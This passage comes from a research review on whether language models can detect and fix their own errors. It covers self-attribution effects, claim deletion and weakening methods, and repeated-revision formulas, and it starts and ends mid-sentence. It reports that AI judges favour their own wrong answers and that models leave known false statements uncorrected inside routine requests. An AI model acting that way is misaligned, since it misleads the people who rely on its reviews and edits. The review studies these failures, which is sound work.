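| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% (user) |

At least one kind of copy produced a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations, or 9 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The largest increase in each of those 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two already had rates of 67% and 77% with the instruction alone.

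The increase could come from the second copy drawing attention to the error, rather than from the label. To test this, Chen, Su and colleagues put the second copy inside Qwen's own reasoning, and the rate rose only from 17% to 23%. The rate was 33% to 40% when an outside copy was in plain brackets or tags, and 70% with the memory message.

But a system message with a meaningless tag instead of "memory" gave only 30%, no better than brackets, so the role label alone doesn't explain the result. Tags such as "retrieved" and "note" gave 63% and 50%, which suggests that the model needs a recognisable name for a claim before it can reject the claim. Chen, Su and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, which they call addressability. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, also found that models judge work more leniently when it appears in their own turn, but that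 just telling them they wrote it has little effect.

Making explicit corrections more often did not lead to more right answers. With the instruction alone, Qwen and Llama already gave the right final answer to 77% and 70% of the arithmetic problems, usually by recalculating without mentioning the error. None of the copies changed these rates significantly. An explicit flag is still useful to a reviser, because a false sentence stays in a biography unless something marks it for deletion. The experiment included no true claims, though, so it cannot show how often the same method would make a model reject one.

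### A formal account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of why generating a token would hide its error from the model. They write h_t for the model's internal state at step t and define

J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_{t−1}, F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T.

Each matrix J_t describes how a small change in one state affects the next, and F combines the effects over T steps. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value of F's eigenvalues. Applying F ten times shrinks a disturbance along the corresponding direction to about a tenth of its size if ρ = 0.8, but increases it about sixfold if ρ = 1.2. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a blind spot exists if and only if ρ is at least 1, because the model's own errors then persist and distort the probabilities it needs to detect them.

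They also claim that a word such as "Wait" restores correction if it disturbs the state strongly enough. Its relative strength κ, between 0 and 1, must exceed

κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The two claims are inconsistent. According to the first, the blind spot exists only when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold κ* is then zero or negative, so any word would meet it. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous in this range. However, they check "Wait" against it at ρ = 0.95, where their first claim implies that there is no blind spot to remove. Their proof also derives the condition κ < κ* and then reverses the inequality.

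A more basic problem is that the proof treats the model's own error as a small disturbance of its state but the user's error as fixed text. In Tsui's test, both errors are fixed text, and the same model processes them.

The experiments do not provide good evidence for the theory. The theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, so the reported agreement between predicted and measured blind-spot rates, with a typical error of 3.2%, comes from a line fitted to the data. The main results also give a blind-spot rate of 64.5% for ordinary generation across four models, but the separate rates for those models average about 36%. Training data and role labels remain better explanations, because changing either one in experiments changed how often models corrected errors.

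### Preference for a model's own writing

A model might also overlook its errors because it favours its own text. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models choose between their own answer and another model's, without telling them which was their own. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics problems and 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. This preference was weaker when the models wrote out long reasoning before choosing.

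These cases are hard for the judge by selection, since it has already failed the question. A model that believes a wrong answer will prefer that answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured

preference for own text = P(chooses own wrong answer) − P(chooses another model's wrong answer),

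with the same competing answer in both cases. Across four earlier experiments that they repeated, the judge's difficulty with the question accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

Models still show some preference for their own text. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, this preference was close to zero in the smallest Qwen2.5 models but reached 12 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge single answers against requirements that a program could check, a task more like reviewing a draft. Some models were over 50% more likely to pass a failed answer if it was their own. On coding tests, the models ranged from 0.83 times as likely, for one Qwen model,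 to 20 times as likely, for GPT-5.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 models were biased towards their own text and nine were biased against it. Familiar wording may partly explain self-preference, since *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites evidence that judges give higher scores to predictable text, whoever wrote it. Self-preference seems to have a real influence that varies between models, but much of what looks like self-preference is the same lack of knowledge that caused the error.

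### Detecting, locating and correcting

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the faulty step and correcting the answer. Three older models each solved 500 school mathematics problems. Each model then judged whether its wrong solutions were correct and tried to correct them, both without help and with a hint it had written about where the error was.

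| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Detected | Corrected, no hint | Corrected, own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 57% | 17% (6–35%) | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 168 | 82% | 27% (20–34%) | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 10% | 29% (22–37%) | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it detected, which is possible because solving a problem again can produce the right answer without the model detecting that the first was wrong. The detection rates are hard to interpret because Li measured them only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

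Li concludes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which resist correction. The evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat, the only strong model of the three, corrected five of its 30 errors, and correcting eight would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The confidence intervals overlap, and the models erred on different problems. The models also classified their own errors as calculation, logic or misreading, and no human checked these classifications. Li says that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight errors with hints and five without.

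Other studies better support a similar claim. Among the 11 models that Chen, Wei and colleagues tested, those with higher accuracy preferred their own wrong answers more often, on both factual questions and mathematics. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many errors that they repeated every time. Neither result is a direct test of whether models can correct these errors, but both suggest that the errors left in a stronger model are harder for that model to recognise.

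### Errors of fact

Nearly all the evidence for the blind spot and the relabelling effect comes from arithmetic and logic, where the prompt contains everything needed to find the answer. If a biography says that Ines Kordahl was born in 1931 and finished her doctorate in 1958 at the age of 24, a model can find the mistake by subtracting, but it cannot calculate whether she was in fact born in 1931.

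Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves, including factual ones. When the error appeared in the user's turn, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of 130 factual errors and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of 76. The same models corrected 65% and 90%, respectively, of the planted errors in word problems. Attributing the error to the user therefore does little to help models correct most of their own factual errors, at least in models of this size. Some of the few corrections may also have occurred because the new prompt happened to produce a different answer.

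The difference between facts and arithmetic is only part of the explanation, because the models also corrected just 4% to 10% of their own mathematical errors. A model's own errors are mostly on problems it can't solve, while planted errors are often on problems it can. The model can in principle catch an arithmetic error by redoing the calculation, but if it misunderstood the problem, it may repeat the misunderstanding.

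A model may be unable to fix all of its errors even when they are pointed out. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), models were shown their own errors. Most used the feedback, but Qwen3-32B reduced only its factual contradictions, by 19%, and produced as much fabricated content as before.

A model can also leave an error uncorrected when it knows the right fact, even if the error is in the user's turn. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then inside routine work requests. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the statements when they stood alone but only 10% inside a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99% to 68%. Depending on the model, 19% to 90% of the original corrections disappeared. The requests discouraged unsolicited comments, so the models were partly following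 instructions.

Qwen3.5-9B assigned the false words similarly low probabilities in both settings, which suggests that the request did not stop it from detecting the error. On a set of requests where the model had corrected nothing, shifting its activations in the direction associated with correction raised the correction rate to 58%. The wording of a revision request therefore also affects whether a model corrects factual errors. A model asked only to make Kordahl's biography read more smoothly may leave in a statement that it would call false if asked directly.

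## Deleting, weakening or replacing a doubtful claim

When a model flags a claim in its draft as doubtful, it can delete the claim, hedge it, weaken it to a less specific claim, or replace it with a different one. Suppose the model flags the year in "Ines Kordahl was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1934". The true year is 1931, and the rest of the sentence is right.

| Action | Edited text | Effect |
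|---|---|---|
| Delete | born in Bergen | True, but gives no date |
| Hedge | born in Bergen, possibly in 1934 | Names the wrong year, with a warning |
| Weaken | born in Bergen in the 1930s | True, but less specific |
| Replace | born in Bergen in 1931 | True |
| Replace | born in Bergen in 1929 | False |

Replacement is the riskiest edit. If the model gave 1934 a probability of 20% and 1931 a probability of 15%, ruling out 1934 raises 1931 to only 15/80, or about 19%. Even a well-calibrated model would therefore usually replace one false year with another. In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment, about a third of the answers that Gemma changed became correct. Weakening the claim to "in the 1930s" is safer because the decade might have a probability of 80% even though no single year exceeds 20%.

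The edits also differ in how much harm they do when the doubted claim is true. If 1934 had been right, deleting the claim would lose the date, weakening it would lose part of the date, and replacing it would turn a true claim into a false one.

### Hedging and weakening

A hedge keeps the model's best guess, but readers may not know how to interpret it. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (*Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, 2025) point out that words such as "likely" have no agreed probability. Even "an 80% chance" could describe the model's confidence or how often such answers are right. They prefer a less specific claim without a hedge. If the weaker claim follows logically from the original, it is at least as likely to be true.

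Their method samples many answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. It starts from the most common answer, adds others step by step, nearest first, and has a model write a claim that covers the whole set. For example, a model might usually answer 2020 when asked when Brexit happened, but sometimes 2016 or 2019. The method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common, because a claim about 2019 and 2020 is easier to word.

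If samples of Kordahl's birth year are 1934, 1931 and 1929, the claim might become "born between 1929 and 1934". Replacing the year with its decade is simpler but can fail near the edge of a decade. If a draft gives 1930 and the true year is 1929, "born in the 1930s" is still false.

### Revising the whole text at once

The simplest way to apply these edits is to ask the model to reread its whole answer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested a typical instruction. The model receives the original question and its answer. It must remove any part it is not confident about or make it less specific, add no information, and return only the revised text.

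The model detects and edits doubtful claims together here, and it produces no scores to inspect. It is also hard to control how cautious the model is. Goren and colleagues added a confidence threshold of 10%, 50% or 90% to the instruction and tested two models on 36 biographies. The results clustered, and a higher threshold did not consistently make the text shorter and more accurate.

### Chain-of-Verification

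Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided the task into four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would check its claims, such as "When was Ines Kordahl born?"
3. It answers the questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

The versions of the method differ mainly in what the prompt contains at step 3. In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers together in a prompt that includes the draft, so it may copy 1934 from the draft. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that does not include the draft. The "factor+revise" version adds a prompt that compares each answer with the draft and marks any conflict. The model then rewrites the text using the facts that passed this comparison, so this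 version often deletes a doubtful fact instead of replacing it.

Most experiments on self-revision use assistants, but this one used Llama 65B, a base model. The researchers put worked examples of each step in the prompt for the model to imitate. They scored its biographies with FActScore:

| Version | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
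| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns gives rough counts per biography. Factor+revise cut unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. The revisions removed a larger share of correct content on 56 questions that asked for lists, such as politicians born in a given city. The best version reduced wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but it also reduced right names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

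About 17% of the names in the original lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. These questions were easier than the original task. For example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York but correctly answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born. A question about Kordahl's birth year is no easier, because it asks for the same fact that the model got wrong in the draft. If 1934 is still the most likely answer, the model will repeat it and the check will confirm the error.

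Open questions worked slightly better than yes/no questions in the factored version, and ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim whether or not it was true.

### Deleting claims below a threshold

When claims are deleted by confidence score, the threshold determines which ones are removed. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to set the threshold so that a chosen share of edited answers contains no false claim. Their method applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set a cutoff.

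1. Collect n answers in which a person or program has marked every claim true or false.
2. For each answer i, find rᵢ, the lowest threshold from which upwards every remaining claim is true.
3. Sort these values. For a permitted failure rate α, use the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below the threshold and join the rest into a text.

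With 99 labelled answers and a permitted failure rate of 20%, the chosen threshold is the 80th smallest of the answers' safe thresholds. If a new answer comes from the same source, its safe threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case everything left in the new answer is true.

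Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-4. On FActScore biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from 30% to 80%, and the answers kept most of their claims.

Huang notes that the guarantee holds on average over many prompts, so answers about obscure people could fail much more often than answers about famous ones. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much the method deletes.

How much true content survives depends on how well the scores rank true claims above false ones. Suppose Kordahl's seven claims have these scores: botanist 98, Norwegian 97, Bergen 85, Oslo 80, doctorate in 1958 70, prize 60 and birth in 1934 40. A threshold of 65 removes the two false claims and keeps the five true ones. If the model had given the invented prize a score of 82, a threshold high enough to remove it would also have removed the place and year of the doctorate. Setting the threshold requires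 labelled answers from outside the model, but the model can then edit without further help.

### Selective abstraction

Goren and colleagues replace a doubtful claim with the most specific version that the model is confident about. They call this selective abstraction. The same model performs every step, each in a new session:

1. Write a draft.
2. Split it into claims.
3. Give each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100. "Born in 1934" might get 40.
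4. For each claim that scores too low, write a series of weaker versions, each of which follows from the one before: "born in 1934", "born in the 1930s", "born in the 20th century". The last option is to omit the claim.
5. Score each version. The three might get 40, 85 and 99.
6. Choose the most specific version above the threshold. A threshold of 80 gives "born in the 1930s", and one of 90 gives "born in the 20th century".
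7. Write the chosen claims as a connected text.

Deletion would remove the date in both cases. In a manual check of 582 weakening steps, 96.2% were valid, meaning the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

The scores are weaker evidence than the steps. The prompt includes the model's score for the original claim and states that more general versions should score higher. This puts the scores in a sensible order but doesn't make a score of 85 mean an 85% chance of being true. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, stated confidence ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for average token probability. P(True) had worked well on Kadavath and colleagues' base models, but its AUROC here was 0.35, worse than guessing.

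### Measuring what an edit keeps

Counting claims cannot show the difference between "born in 1934" and "born in the 1930s", since each is one claim. Goren and colleagues therefore measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. Let E be the set of all things of the same kind as the subject, such as all people, and E_c the set of those for which claim c would be true. The information in the claim is

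I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|.

A claim has a value of 0 if what it says is true of everyone, and 1 if it is true of exactly one person. The counts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which lists 12,352,844 people. Of these, 20,313 were born in London, so "Alan Turing was born in London" has a value between 0 and 1.

I(c) = 1 − log 20,313 / log 12,352,844 ≈ 0.39.

"Born in England" fits 135,340 people and has a value of about 0.28. A claim's value falls by about 0.14 each time the number of people it fits grows tenfold. If Wikidata listed 100,000 people born in 1934 and a million born in the 1930s, Kordahl's birth year would have a value of 0.29 and her birth decade 0.15, so weakening the claim from the year to the decade would keep about half of its information.

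*Coverage* is the total information in the edited text divided by the total in the draft. It is a form of retention that gives partial credit for weaker claims. It counts false claims as information too, so the calculation would be the same if Turing had not been born in London.

The values for single claims are imprecise. Goren and colleagues compared 500 of them with estimates by an AI agent that could search the web. The correlation was 0.75, but the average difference was 0.135, which is larger than the difference between the values for "born in London" and "born in England". The measure is therefore better suited to comparing methods over thousands of claims than to judging a single edit.

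### How the methods compare

Goren and colleagues tested five models that reason before answering: GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-4B. The prompts were 183 biography requests from FActScore and 76 questions on 38 subjects from LongFact. The drafts averaged 50 to 60 claims.

A fact-checking agent, also running on gpt-oss-120b, searched Wikipedia for each claim, read the relevant pages and labelled the claim supported or unsupported. In a comparison with manual labels for 500 claims, 92% of the claims the agent labelled supported were correct, and it labelled 91% of the correct claims supported. *Risk* is the share of claims the agent labelled unsupported. This includes true details that are missing from Wikipedia, so part of any measured improvement may come from making obscure true details vaguer.

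They compared selective abstraction with seven alternatives:

- deleting claims below the threshold
- revising the whole text once
- repeating that revision up to four times
- revising each low-scoring claim separately, with no series of weaker versions
- asking the model to write less specifically from the start
- sampling five answers and keeping what they agree on
- Chain-of-Verification

Changing the threshold produces a series of edited texts, from nearly complete and risky to short and safe. Plotting risk R against coverage φ gives a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it is

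AURC = ∫ R(φ) dφ.

A lower area is better. Kordahl's draft has a risk of 29%, because two of its seven claims are false. An editor that removed information at random would leave the risk at about 29% at every level of coverage, so the area would be 0.29. If the risk fell in a straight line to zero with coverage, the area would be half that. The table shows how much selective abstraction reduced the area compared with the two alternatives that also have an adjustable threshold.

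| Model | Versus deletion, FActScore | Versus deletion, LongFact | Versus claim-by-claim revision, FActScore | Versus claim-by-claim revision, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 10.7% | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | 20.4% | −0.4% | 7.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 14.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.2% | 11.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
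| Average | 20.7% | 13.2% | 7.1% | 8.3% |

Weakening was better than deletion for every model on both sets of prompts. Its advantage over claim-by-claim revision was much smaller, and it had no advantage for gpt-oss-120b's biographies. Claim-by-claim revision also scores each claim and lets the model weaken it, so the ordered series of versions seems to add little beyond that.

However, the two comparisons do not cover the same part of the curve, because each uses only the coverage levels that both of the methods it compares reach. At least one of the published figures for gpt-oss-20b is wrong, because the reported improvement of 11.3% lies outside its confidence interval of 16.4% to 23.0%.

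Whole-text revision and Chain-of-Verification each produce a single text rather than a curve, so Goren and colleagues compared each method's risk with that of selective abstraction at the same coverage. The figures below show how many percentage points higher the risk was than with selective abstraction.

| Model | Whole-text revision, FActScore | Whole-text revision, LongFact | Chain-of-Verification, FActScore | Chain-of-Verification, LongFact |
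|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 39.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.7 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 15.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.2 | −1.9 | 19.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.4 | 4.4 | 24.9 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.4 | 15.9 | 12.2 | 15.0 |
| Average | 11.2 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 20.6 |

A single instruction to reread the text matched selective abstraction on LongFact for GPT-5.2 and slightly beat it for gpt-oss-20b, but it was clearly worse on biographies for all five models. Chain-of-Verification did worse on average on both sets. Because the risk cannot be smaller than the gap, at least 39.6% of the claims in GPT-5.2's LongFact answers lacked support in Wikipedia after Chain-of-Verification. Some of the single-text methods also produced texts with more information than the draft, so the models must have added claims while revising.

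Writing less specifically from the start left the risk 12.0 points higher than selective abstraction did on FActScore and 9.6 points higher on LongFact. Combining five samples left it 16.2 points higher on FActScore and 26.1 on LongFact. Repeated revision also did worse than selective abstraction at the same coverage.

Selective abstraction is slow because the model has to process dozens of claims. On ten biographies, it raised gpt-oss-20b's average time from 8.5 to 80 seconds, even with the claims processed in parallel. Having the same model reason for longer before writing took about as long (88.5 seconds). This reduced risk less than selective abstraction did at a threshold of 50 or 80, but it did not make the text less specific.

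### What else an edit changes

One of Goren and colleagues' examples shows several side effects together. In a draft by gpt-oss-20b, the film director George Cukor was born on 4 August 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota, and died on 11 August 1993 at the age of 94. In fact, he was born in New York in July 1899 and died in 1983. With a threshold of 75, the edit changed the date of birth to "the 1890s", which removed the correct year along with the wrong day and month. The false birthplace and date of death stayed because the model assigned them higher confidence. A reader could still work out the approximate year of birth from the date of death and the age.

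At that threshold, the risk fell from 70% to 38% and coverage fell to 68%. A threshold of 98 reduced the risk to 17% but left only 18% of the information. At 98, the text included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

Editing can also remove something another sentence depends on. If a biography mentions a prize and then describes the ceremony, deleting the prize makes the ceremony hard to understand. Goren and colleagues looked for such links in ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b and found 114 among 619 claims. Selective abstraction left only four of the dependent claims unclear. Their count excludes claims that are false because another is false, such as an age calculated from the wrong birth year.

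Links between claims matter more in an argument or calculation, where a step may be useless without the ones before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends threshold deletion to such texts, using a graph of which claims follow from which to keep the remaining claims coherent as well as true. For Kordahl, deleting her birth year would also delete the age derived from it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that a correct graph may not be available in practice.

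The final rewriting can introduce errors. Goren and colleagues had AI judges compare 500 rewritten texts with the claims selected for them. The rewriting fully preserved 95.6% of the claims, partly preserved 2.0%, omitted 2.1% and distorted 0.2%. The test did not look separately for new claims, which can arise when a model joins two statements. A draft about the Marburg virus gave "31 confirmed human cases, including six in Europe", but the edited version gave "31 confirmed human cases in Europe", which placed all 31 there.

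*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether models notice small changes of this kind. Each of 80 passages had one planted change, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether the altered passage still meant the same as the original. In one version, only the planted words differed. In another, Gemma 4 31B had also reworded the rest of the passage, with instructions to keep all its facts.

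Rewording made the judges miss the planted change 23 to 60 percentage points more often, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it stood alone but approved it in the reworded passage, calling it minor. A short checklist of things to compare, including certainty, frequency and scope, lowered the miss rate by 24 to 76 points. In a review of 24 reworded passages, 20 had possible shifts in meaning besides the planted one. The rewriter had to reword every other sentence, so an ordinary revision should cause fewer shifts, but the results still favour changing only the doubtful words.

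### When a safer text is less useful

An edit can make a text more accurate but less useful to its reader. Goren and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs, each with a draft and a version edited by selective abstraction, at thresholds from 50 to 90. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair three times without being told which text was the draft. It was asked which answer would be more useful to the person who had asked the question, considering both accuracy and detail, and it could look up facts on the web.

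| Model that wrote the text | Edited version preferred | Tie | Draft preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 58 | 21 | 21 |

A human judge agreed with the majority verdict on 25 of the 30 pairs they rated. The overall preference for the edited texts comes entirely from the four open models. GPT-5.2 was the strongest model tested, and its drafts were usually preferred to the edited versions. In many of those cases, the two versions were about equally accurate, but the draft was more detailed or better organised. With only 20 pairs per model, the exact proportions are uncertain, but the difference between GPT-5.2 and the others is large.

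Accurate drafts leave less for any edit to improve. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, edited GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. Unlike selective abstraction, their system scores claims against evidence, but it makes the same choice between keeping, weakening and omitting each one. A supported claim earns 1 point, a supported weaker version 0.6 and an omission 0, while an unsupported claim of either kind costs 1 point. If the original has a probability p of being supported and the weaker version a probability q, the average scores are

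keep: 2p − 1, weaken: 1.6q − 1, omit: 0.

For Kordahl's birth year, with p at 20% and q at 80%, keeping the claim scores −0.6 and weakening it scores 0.28, so weakening is best. If q were below 62.5%, deleting the claim would be better. These cutoffs assume that a weaker claim is worth 0.6 of the original, which won't be true for every reader, since someone compiling a table of birth years can't use a decade.

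In GPT-5.4's drafts, 92.3% of the claims had support. The average score was 0.846 for the drafts, 0.902 after deletion and 0.913 after weakening, so most of the gain came from removing unsupported claims by either method. Refusing whole answers scored only 0.607. The threshold mattered more than the choice between deleting and weakening. With fixed thresholds not tuned on labelled examples, weakening scored 0.852, barely better than the original drafts, because it made too many supported claims vague.

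## What happens when the revision pass is repeated

One pass of self-revision leaves many false claims in a text, so an obvious next step is to run another. If the model replaces the claims it doubts, each pass corrects some false claims but also makes some true ones false, and accuracy settles at a level that depends on how often each happens. If the model only deletes claims, it can't reintroduce false ones, but it also removes some true ones. A further pass can also damage parts of the text that were not meant to change.

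### A model of repeated correction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe the process with two rates. CL, the confidence level, is the chance that a right answer is still right after a pass. CS, the critique score, is the chance that a pass turns a wrong answer into a right one. The right answers after pass t are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

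Accₜ = Accₜ₋₁ × CL + (1 − Accₜ₋₁) × CS.

Accuracy stops changing when a pass fixes as many answers as it breaks. If A is the accuracy at that point, it is the same before and after the pass, so

A = A × CL + (1 − A) × CS, which gives A = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

Subtracting A from both sides of the first equation leaves

Accₜ − A = (CL − CS) × (Accₜ₋₁ − A).

Each pass therefore multiplies the distance from A by α = CL − CS, and after t passes

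Accₜ = A − αᵗ × (A − Acc₀).

If α is 0.9, about 35% of the distance remains after ten passes. If α is 0.2, practically none does.

A is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for a model that starts below it. A model that starts above A gets worse with every pass. This happened when Yang and colleagues used the prompt "Are you sure?" with Llama3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Such a prompt makes a model abandon right answers, which lowers CL and therefore A.

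The paper tests the formula by estimating both rates from a single pass and comparing the predicted curve with measured accuracy over five passes. The tests covered eight models and eight sets of questions, though not every combination, and the revision prompt just asked the question again. The predicted and measured curves lie close together in the plots, but the paper gives no average error. In a further test, the initial accuracy was set to values from 0% to 100%, and accuracy always converged to the same level. This supports the formula less than it seems to, because the prompt contained only the previous answer, and a random process with no other memory normally settles to the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts.

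### From one pass to many

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran only one revision pass, but they published the counts that the formula needs. One of their tests used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered 16.5% correctly at first and 23.5% after criticising and revising its answers. It was right both times on 8.0% of the questions, broke a right answer on 8.5%, fixed a wrong one on 15.5% and was wrong both times on 68.0%. The two rates are therefore

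CL = 8.0 / 16.5 = 0.485 and CS = 15.5 / 83.5 = 0.186,

and the ceiling is

A = 0.186 / (1 − 0.485 + 0.186) = 26.5%.

Since α is 0.30, the first pass covers 70% of the distance to the limit of 26.5%. The formula predicts 25.6% accuracy after two passes and 26.2% after three, so all further passes together would add only three points to the first revision. Individual answers would keep changing even at the limit, where each pass would make about half of the right answers wrong and correct an equal number of wrong ones.

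The same calculation gives very different ceilings for other models and tasks. The last column below is calculated from Stav and colleagues' counts.

| Model and task | First answers | After one pass | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.5% | 23.5% | 48% | 19% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 73% | 16% | 37.0% |
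| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 62% | 20% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Large, logic problems | 34.6% | 65.0% | 94% | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, logic problems | 60.7% | 82.9% | 99% | 58% | 99% |

In the logic problems, the model must set each variable to true or false so that a long formula is true. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. A model that can check a right answer is unlikely to replace it, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong on these problems, compared with up to 13.25% on the other tests.

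Stav and colleagues also had two AI judges rate how easy the answers in each part of the reasoning test were to check. Average gains tended to be larger on the parts with higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.65). A birth year in a biography would rate low, because nothing in the text shows whether it is right.

Some of the fixes on Humanity's Last Exam may also be luck. A model that drops a wrong option and picks at random from five others is right 20% of the time, about the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fixed its errors. A model revising a biography has no short list of options to pick from, so a random replacement would be right less often.

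### When the rates are not constant

All these ceilings assume that CL and CS are the same in every pass. Yang and colleagues plotted both rates for Llama3-8B and found them nearly constant. In general, though, the fixing rate would probably fall in later passes, because the easiest errors are fixed first.

Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. On each pass, it has an 80% chance of fixing each of 20 wrong answers, and it cannot fix the other 80. The first pass fixes 16, so CS, the share of wrong answers fixed, is 16%. The second fixes about 3 of the remaining 84, or less than 4%. If the model never makes a right answer wrong, the formula predicts that accuracy will reach 100%, even though the model cannot fix 80 of the answers.

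Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment shows how misleading the formula could be for facts. Gemma corrected roughly 16% of its wrong answers and made fewer than 1% of its right ones wrong, so the formula puts the ceiling on its accuracy above 90%. Its accuracy after one revision was 79%, and rereading can't supply facts the model never learned.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, object that Yang and colleagues' model can't describe accuracy that rises and then falls. In one experiment, their system, built on small open models, solved 45% of word problems at first, 87% after two passes and 12% after six. But they had limited the length of the first answers, which left much to repair, and they used deliberately mismatched prompts from the third pass on. Their equation for average accuracy is the same as Yang and colleagues', and accuracy fell because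 the mismatched prompts changed its rates.

### Early claims of success

Madaan and colleagues popularised repeated self-revision in 2023 with Self-Refine, in which a model writes feedback on its own output, revises it and repeats. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints their results, which include large gains on tasks that depend on preference. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 for dialogue replies and from 3.8 to 36.2 for rewriting text with the opposite sentiment. Gains on reasoning were modest. This difference makes sense because a model can make a reply more engaging without knowing anything new.

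Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some reported gains in reasoning relied on the correct answers. If a program compares each attempt with an answer key and stops as soon as the attempt is right, the model never gets a chance to break a right answer. CL is then 1, and the formula becomes

Accₜ = 1 − (1 − CS)ᵗ × (1 − Acc₀),

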